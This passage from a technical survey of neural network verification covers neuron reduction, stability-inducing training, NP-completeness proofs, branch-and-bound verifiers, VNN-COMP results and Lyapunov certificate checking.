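The reduced network is equivalent to the original only in exact arithmetic. Multiplying the weight matrices on a computer introduces rounding errors, which Zhong and colleagues do not bound.

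### Dropping neurons and bounding the error

A program can also delete a neuron that does switch, if it accounts for every value the neuron could contribute. Suppose the neuron's output lies between $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ over the input set, and its weight to neuron $i$ in the next layer is $w_{ij}$. The program deletes the neuron and adds the interval $w_{ij}[\alpha_j, \beta_j]$ to the bias of neuron $i$.

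In the example above, $d$ ranges from 0 to 2 and has weight −1. Dropping it changes the output from $m - d - 1$ to $m - 1 + [-2, 0]$. No neuron cuts the square any more, but the computed output range grows from the exact $[-1, 3]$ to $[-3, 3]$. If outputs below −2 are unsafe, checking the reduced network gives a false alarm.

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, prove that this method never misses an output. For any given input, the dropped neurons contribute a specific value that lies in the interval. If the bias takes that value, the next layer receives the same pre-activations as in the original network. The same holds for each later layer, so the reduced network's possible outputs always include the original output, and if the reduced network is safe, the original is too.

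Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, use this result to shrink a network before storing its reachable set as a hybrid zonotope. They give each neuron the score

$$h_j = (\beta_j - \alpha_j)\sum_i |w_{ij}| ,$$

which is the total width that dropping it would add to the next layer's biases. The program drops every neuron with a score of at most $\rho$, a limit set by the user. If it drops $q$ neurons from a layer, the total width of the error in the next layer is at most $\rho q$. For example, a neuron that ranges from 0 to 0.1 and has outgoing weights 2 and −3 scores 0.5. Setting $\rho = 0$ removes only neurons that have a constant output or no effect on the next layer, so nothing is lost.

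The limit $\rho q$ applies only to the error at the next layer, because later weights can magnify the error before it reaches the output. The computed output set includes the magnified error, so the safety proof remains valid, but the user cannot tell from $\rho$ alone how much larger the set will be.

Zhang and Xu tested the reduction on a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers, allowing each pixel to change by a small amount:

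| Layer | Original neurons | Left, change of 0.001 | Left, change of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 2,613 | 2,752 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 251 | 513 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 115 | 114 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 176 | 113 |
| 5 | 512 | 56 | 51 |
| 6 | 512 | 84 | 269 |
| Total | 62,464 | 3,295 | 3,812 |

The reduction removes about 95% of the neurons. The paper says each layer shrinks by 90%, but the last one shrinks by 84% or 47%. Reducing the network and computing the reachable set took 3.19 seconds on average.

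Much of this saving may come from neurons that are always off. Zhong and colleagues removed 90% of a CIFAR-10 network of the same size without any error. Ladner and Althoff found that most of the neurons they merged in a ReLU network were always off, so allowing a larger error removed few additional neurons. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, raising the error tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the share of neurons left only from 56% to 55%, but the share of images they could verify fell from 100% to 76%.

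Dropping neurons may not help exact enumeration. Dropping a single neuron can turn every bias in the next layer into an interval, and each interval bias acts like an extra input to the network. In an ACAS Xu network, this could add 50 inputs to the original five, and the maximum number of pieces grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

Reducing the network does speed up verification of ACAS Xu when the verifier uses approximate sets. Ladner and Althoff reduced one network to 61% of its neurons and cut the verification time for one property from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. Their verifier splits the input set repeatedly, and it could use the same reduced network on every part because intervals that are valid for the whole set are also valid for any subset. They also mention an earlier method that shrank ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons, but its output sets had a radius of up to $10^{17}$, far too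 large to prove anything.

### Training for stability

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues introduced a penalty for unstable neurons in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For a neuron whose pre-activation lies between $\ell$ and $u$, they add

$$-\tanh(1 + \ell u)$$

to the quantity that training minimises. If $\ell$ and $u$ have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If they have opposite signs and are far from zero, it is close to 1. A range of −1 to 3 gives 0.96, while 1 to 3 gives almost exactly −1. The function is smooth, so training can gradually move a neuron's range to one side of zero. The ranges come from interval arithmetic, which overestimates them, so the penalty covers every neuron that really is unstable.

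Before adding the penalty, Xiao and colleagues made the weights sparse, because an LP or MILP with fewer non-zero weights is easier to solve. They started with an MNIST network trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training). Their MILP verifier proved only 19% of images robust, even with a limit of one hour per image. After they used $\ell_1$ regularisation and removed very small weights, it proved 89% with a limit of two minutes. Removing neurons that rarely switched between active and inactive on the training data raised this to 92%, at an average of 6.4 seconds per image. Test accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.94% across these steps.

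The stability penalty then cut the average time to 0.49 seconds. The table compares networks with and without the penalty, all of them with sparse weights:

| Images and allowed change | Test accuracy without / with, % | Proved robust without / with, % | Time with penalty, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 / 98.68 | 91.58 / 94.33 | 0.49 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 / 98.10 | 86.45 / 89.79 | 1.13 |
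| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 / 97.33 | 77.99 / 80.68 | 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 / 61.12 | 45.53 / 45.93 | 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 / 40.45 | 7.09 / 20.27 | 22.33 |

On MNIST, verification became 4 to 13 times faster and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A stronger penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16% of what it was without the penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but accuracy fell by one percentage point.

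On CIFAR-10, the speedup was only 1.6 to 3.7 times, and the loss of accuracy was much larger. With the larger allowed change, the share of images proved robust nearly tripled, but the share on which a standard attack failed fell from 31.28% without the penalty to 26.78% with it. These attack figures are upper limits on true robustness, so the penalty probably made robustness easier to prove without making the network more robust, and may have made it less robust.

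In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) criticise this penalty because it depends on ranges computed for one size of change, and verification can slow down again when the size differs. For each training image, their method searches for a nearby image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, then penalises the difference, so it needs no ranges. The penalty gives small layers more weight, because forcing stability on wide middle layers could limit what the network can learn. They report verification speedups of up to 450% with accuracy preserved. Because the training compares only pairs of images, it can't guarantee that any neuron is stable, and a verifier still has to check which ones are.

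Training for stability suits small input sets. A neuron can stay on under every small change to one image and stay off under every small change to another, so it still helps the network tell the two apart. If every neuron were stable over the whole input domain, the network would be a single affine function. The penalty is therefore less promising for large input sets, such as the one in ACAS Xu Property 2.

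Also, a neuron that is stable around one image may not be stable around another. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) measured the share of neurons that stay stable across a whole group of verification questions, in networks trained with the standard method and five others. This share varied considerably with the dataset, the layer and the training method.

### Which network has the proof?

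Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, object that training for stability does "not verify the original neural network". An auditor checking the safety of a network that a company already uses can't rely on a proof about a retrained version. The objection doesn't apply to exact removal or to dropping neurons with an error term, because those proofs also hold for the original network.

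Xiao and colleagues treat training and verification as a single design problem. On this view, the network trained for stability needs the proof because it is the one that goes into use. This reasoning holds when the developer controls the training and can accept the loss of accuracy. It also applies to a designer who narrows the early layers to limit the number of regions. ACAS Xu would be a reasonable candidate because its networks only approximate a table of scores, and a retrained network could be compared with the same table. But the developer would have to repeat any tests or approvals completed for the old network.

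Duong and colleagues reduce the number of neurons left to split without changing the network. Once the search has fixed the states of a few neurons, their verifier looks for others that have become stable as a result.

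## Splitting only when a safety question needs it

Most users only need to know whether the output can be unsafe, which does not require computing every piece of the reachable set. A single unsafe input proves that it can, and a good bound can rule out unsafe outputs in thousands of pieces at once. The leading verifiers therefore start with an over-approximation and split the set only where the approximation is too loose.

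The difference in running time can be large. Computing the exact sets for ACAS Xu Property 1 on all 45 networks with face lattices took nearly nine hours. In the 2026 competition, the verifier PyRAT proved the same property on all 45 in about 75 seconds, not counting startup, according to timings by Ladner and colleagues. PyRAT ran on newer hardware with a GPU, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 400-fold gap.

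### Why the question is NP-complete

*Reluplex* gave a proof in 2017 that the safety question is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

The first half shows that the problem is in NP, meaning that a "yes" answer (some allowed input produces an unsafe output) has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. The input itself could serve as the certificate, but the 2017 proof did not show that its coordinates can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, and solving a single LP determines whether any input with that pattern produces an unsafe output. If the number of ReLU neurons is fixed, so is the number of patterns, and trying them all takes only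 polynomial time.

The second half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses. Each clause joins three terms with "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. The task is to find values that make every clause true. Sälzer and Lange turn the formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and the output is

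$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|x_i - \tfrac12\big| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - s_j).$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. $s_j$ is the sum of the three terms of clause $j$, with $x_i$ for a variable and $1 - x_i$ for its negation. For the clause "A or B or not C", for example, the neuron is $\max(0, C - A - B)$, which is 1 when A and B are 0 and C is 1, and 0 for the other seven combinations.

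The safety question is whether the output can equal $n/2$. Each absolute value is at most 1/2, and reaches 1/2 only if the input is exactly 0 or 1. The clause neurons can only lower the output, and they leave it unchanged only if every clause has a true term. The output can therefore reach $n/2$ exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for every network would also solve every 3SAT problem quickly. (The 2017 proof had a component that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it accepted every value in between.)

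This construction needs only one hidden layer, so the question can be hard even for shallow networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it also remains NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer when depth is unlimited.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular instances can be much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 random 3SAT formulas of up to 100 variables, encoded as one-layer networks in much the same way. Four tools solved all 100 within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per formula.

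Proving a network safe is harder than finding a violation, because the verifier has to rule out a violation in every activation pattern. Branch and bound can do this for many patterns at once.

### Branch and bound

To prove that an output stays below a limit, a branch-and-bound verifier starts with the whole input set and does the following:

1. It computes an upper bound on the output over the current region, using an over-approximation.
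2. If the bound is below the limit, the region is safe and needs no further work.
3. Otherwise it tries one or more inputs from the region. If any of them produces an unsafe output, the search ends with a counterexample.
4. If not, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on both halves. It can either fix an unstable neuron as on in one half and off in the other, or cut the range of an input.

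The worked example with seven pieces shows how this saves work. Its output on the square $[-1,1]^2$ is $\max(0, h_1+h_2-1)$, with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1-x_2)$. The approximate star method gives a bound of 2, so if outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the search has to split:

| Region | Upper bound | What happens | Exact pieces in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 2 | Split on $h_1$ | 7 |
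| $h_1$ off | 1 | Safe | 3 |
| $h_1$ on | 2 | Split on $h_2$ | 4 |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ on | 1 | Safe | 2 |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | 1 | Safe | 2 |

With $h_1$ off, the output cannot exceed 1 whatever the states of the other two neurons, so one bound covers three pieces. With $h_1$ on, the bound is still too high because the triangle for $h_2$ allows a value of 1 at the corner $(1,1)$, where the true value is 0. After the second split, the verifier has proved safety with three regions instead of seven, without splitting the last neuron. In a larger network, a region with 20 unsplit unstable neurons could contain a million pieces, and a single bound could prove them all safe.

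The choice of which neuron to split matters. If the verifier had split the last neuron first, the half with that neuron off would have been safe at once, but the other half would still have had a bound of 2.

Splitting the inputs also works here. Splitting $x_1$ at 0, and then the right half at 1/2, gives three boxes whose bounds are 1/3, 0.8 and 1.4. Smaller boxes can narrow the ranges of many neurons at once, but when the input is an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel changes very little. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, which encloses the outputs in zonotopes, splits both at once.

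Neuron splitting always finishes in principle, because an LP gives the exact answer once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron in a region, but it can take exponential time in the worst case.

In practice, verifiers differ mostly in how quickly they compute good bounds and how few regions they need. α,β-CROWN includes the conditions from earlier splits when it optimises its linear bounds, so it doesn't have to solve an LP for every region. NeuralSAT, by Duong and colleagues, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it rules out a branch, it records a combination of neuron states that cannot lead to a violation, so it can skip that combination elsewhere in the search.

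### Approximating first in nnenum and NNV

Nnenum's later mode first tries quick approximations and splits a neuron only if they cannot prove the property. It then approximates again on each half. The splits are exact, so the tool can still settle any question given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes this method as using several levels of approximation on top of star sets.

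For Property 1 on network 1-1, exact enumeration took 10 seconds in 2020, and the 2026 version of nnenum took one second on a larger machine. On the other networks, nnenum took up to 78 seconds for the same property, so the first approximation was not always enough.

NNV also approximates first, but if that fails, it applies exact analysis to the whole input set, even if most of that set would have been easy to prove safe separately.

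### Removing the part that is already safe

A bound that is too loose to prove a whole region safe may still prove part of it safe. In the example, the linear upper bound on the output is $x_1 + 1$, so the output can reach 1.5 only where $x_1 \ge 1/2$. The verifier can discard the other three quarters of the square. Recomputing the bound on the remaining quarter gives 1.4, which is below 1.5, so two bounds prove the network safe without branching.

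*Clip-and-Verify* builds this kind of step into α,β-CROWN. It removes the parts of a region that cannot contain a violation and uses linear constraints to tighten the ranges of neurons inside the network. It works with both input and neuron splitting. In the 2025 competition report, the α,β-CROWN team says that *Clip-and-Verify* cut the problem size and the running time by more than half each on networks that certify the stability of control systems.

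A related method in CORA repeatedly encloses the inputs that might be unsafe, so later steps work on a smaller set.

### Cutting along a neuron's boundary

Cutting one input at a time can fail on very simple networks. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example

$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, y - x), \qquad 0 \le x, y \le 1,$$

which equals the larger of $x$ and $y$. Its output never exceeds 1, but the first bound is 3/2. Suppose the verifier keeps halving the range of $x$ and looks at the half that contains $x = 1$. After $k$ cuts, the bound there is

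$$\frac{2^k + 2}{2^k + 1},$$

which gives 4/3, 6/5, 10/9 and so on. It gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, because the second neuron is still unstable in that half.

A single cut along $y = x$ solves the problem, since the second neuron is stable on both sides. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts as follows:

1. It chooses an unstable neuron and takes the linear bounds on its pre-activation.
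2. It rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut.
3. It solves small LPs to find the range of each new coordinate. These LPs involve only the inputs and the earlier cuts, not the whole network.
4. It computes bounds in the new coordinates, then again in the original ones, keeping the neuron states it has established.

In the example, the bound is still 3/2 in the rotated coordinates, where the box around each triangular half is larger than the half itself. In the last step, DCut returns to the original coordinates with both neurons known to be on, so the output simplifies to $y$, which is at most 1.

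Deeper neurons usually have different lower and upper linear bounds. DCut may then create three subproblems: one where the neuron is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and one where it could be either. Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the search finishes.

On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an older tool that halves one input range at a time, in 94% of instances. In one instance of Property 1, DCut proved 17,532 subproblems safe, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal. In one instance of Property 3, the numbers were 64 and 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 12% of instances, because solving its LPs takes time. DCut also uses a different linear approximation from ReluVal, taken from Neurify, so the cuts may not account for the whole reduction in subproblems. The evaluation doesn't include α,β-CROWN or the other current leading tools.

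### Which tools lead

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs each tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for every question. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The organisers scale the scores so that every benchmark has the same weight.

α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, followed by CORA, NNV and nnenum. In 2026, PyRAT came third behind vibecheck, NeuralSAT came fourth and CORA sixth. Of the 3373 questions in the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 94% and vibecheck 92%. NNV solved 59%, CORA 53% and nnenum 41%, though CORA and nnenum did not enter every benchmark.

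The next table shows the percentage of questions that four tools solved on some of the 2026 benchmarks. The size is the number of weights and biases.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Size | α,β-CROWN | NNV | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 100 | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 4 | 203,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 100 | 83 | 83 | 78 |
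| SAT ReLU (3SAT formulas) | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | 100 | 50 | 99 | 31 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 100 | 63 | 97 | 44 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| MetaRoom (indoor images) | 5376 | 466,000–7.4 million | 99 | 96 | 90 | 52 |
| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 84 | 58 | 78 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 80 | 53 | 0 | not entered |
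| TinyImageNet | 9408 | 3.6 million | 89 | 45 | 0 | not entered |
| VGGNet16 | 150,000 | 138 million | 100 | 0 | not entered | 0 |

The reachability tools do well on ACAS Xu and on some networks with hundreds or even thousands of inputs, but much worse on most large image networks. Size alone does not explain this pattern. The safeNLP networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, but with 30 inputs such a layer can create more than $10^{29}$ regions. The TLLVerifyBench networks have only two inputs, but nnenum proved only 3 of the 20 safe instances, probably because many of the networks are very large.

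The percentages count both proofs of safety and counterexamples. On SAT ReLU, NNV found a solution to every formula that had one, but did not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable. On the CORA benchmark, NNV's 104 correct answers were all counterexamples. NNV's entry included a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of its "safe" answers on large networks may not be proofs.

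Many safety questions need no splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, but never splits. It solved 46% of the main track, more than nnenum. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 safe instances, so the other 85 needed tighter bounds or splitting.

Branch and bound also has limits. Before the competition, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image networks trained to be easy to certify, allowing 1000 seconds per question. About 5% timed out overall, and 14% timed out for one of the networks. The competition version of α,β-CROWN solved 63% of a set of 60 questions chosen to include many of the difficult ones.

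### When enumerating regions first was faster

Yarbrough and colleagues found a task on which listing the regions first worked much better. The stability certificates that their tool, Hyperlyve, checks are called Lyapunov functions. Besides being zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, such a function must fall as the system moves, which guarantees that the system returns to rest. Here a ReLU network $V$ computes the function, and the tool has to prove that

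$$V(x) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) < 0$$

for all states $x$ in a given domain, apart from a tiny area around the resting point. The function $f$ gives the system's direction and speed of motion, and is usually nonlinear.

Yarbrough and colleagues gave the same task to α,β-CROWN and vibecheck as a single verification problem, with a one-hour limit. The table shows the times for valid Lyapunov functions. The region counts come from their training experiments with the same systems and network sizes, so the counts for the timed networks may differ somewhat.

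| System | Inputs | Regions | α,β-CROWN, s | vibecheck, s | Hyperlyve, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 37 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | over 3600 | over 3600 | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model, 3 nodes | 3 | 85 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Epidemic model, 5 nodes | 5 | 46 | 139.7 | over 3600 | 3.2 |
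| Epidemic model, 6 nodes | 6 | 256 | 21.8 | over 3600 | 3.4 |
| Epidemic model, 7 to 10 nodes | 7–10 | 107–184 | over 3600 | over 3600 | 3.2–3.3 |

Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor and α,β-CROWN on a data-centre GPU. For α,β-CROWN, Yarbrough and colleagues also turned on the clipping method of *Clip-and-Verify*, which substantially improved its times, and chose the kind of splitting that worked best. The comparison does not seem biased against α,β-CROWN, although its developers might have found better settings.

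Enumeration worked well here because there were few regions. The networks for the epidemic model have only 24 neurons and at most a few hundred regions, even with ten inputs. Most of the other systems have two to four inputs, which also keeps the number of regions manageable. Enumeration would be much harder for ACAS Xu Property 7, which has at least hundreds of millions of pieces.

The conditions also become much simpler inside each region, where $V$ is affine. Hyperlyve can prove that $V$ is positive by checking the region's corners, and because the gradient $\nabla V$ is constant, $f$ is the only nonlinear part of the second condition. Over the whole domain, a verifier has to bound a changing gradient multiplied by a nonlinear function, and the errors in the two bounds compound. An ordinary safety question about a ReLU network gains less from enumeration because it has no nonlinear $f$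 to separate from the network.

Hyperlyve still uses branch and bound to check the second condition within each region. This step can take longer than the enumeration. The robot arm has fewer regions than the Lorenz system but took 12 times as long, probably because its equations include trigonometric functions and a neural controller with 256 neurons.

Branch and bound can solve some Lyapunov problems. The 2026 competition included 80 questions about the Lyapunov stability of neural controllers, with six inputs and an average time limit under 30 seconds. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80.

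When violations were common in an invalid Lyapunov function, the three tools usually found the first one in about two seconds. On a nearly valid function for the robot arm, Hyperlyve took 13 seconds to find a violation and α,β-CROWN took 3160 seconds, while vibecheck timed out. Hyperlyve can also continue after the first violation and return one from every region that has any. For an early version of the robot arm's function, it found 545 violations in 136 seconds, and the training program could use all of them to correct the network.
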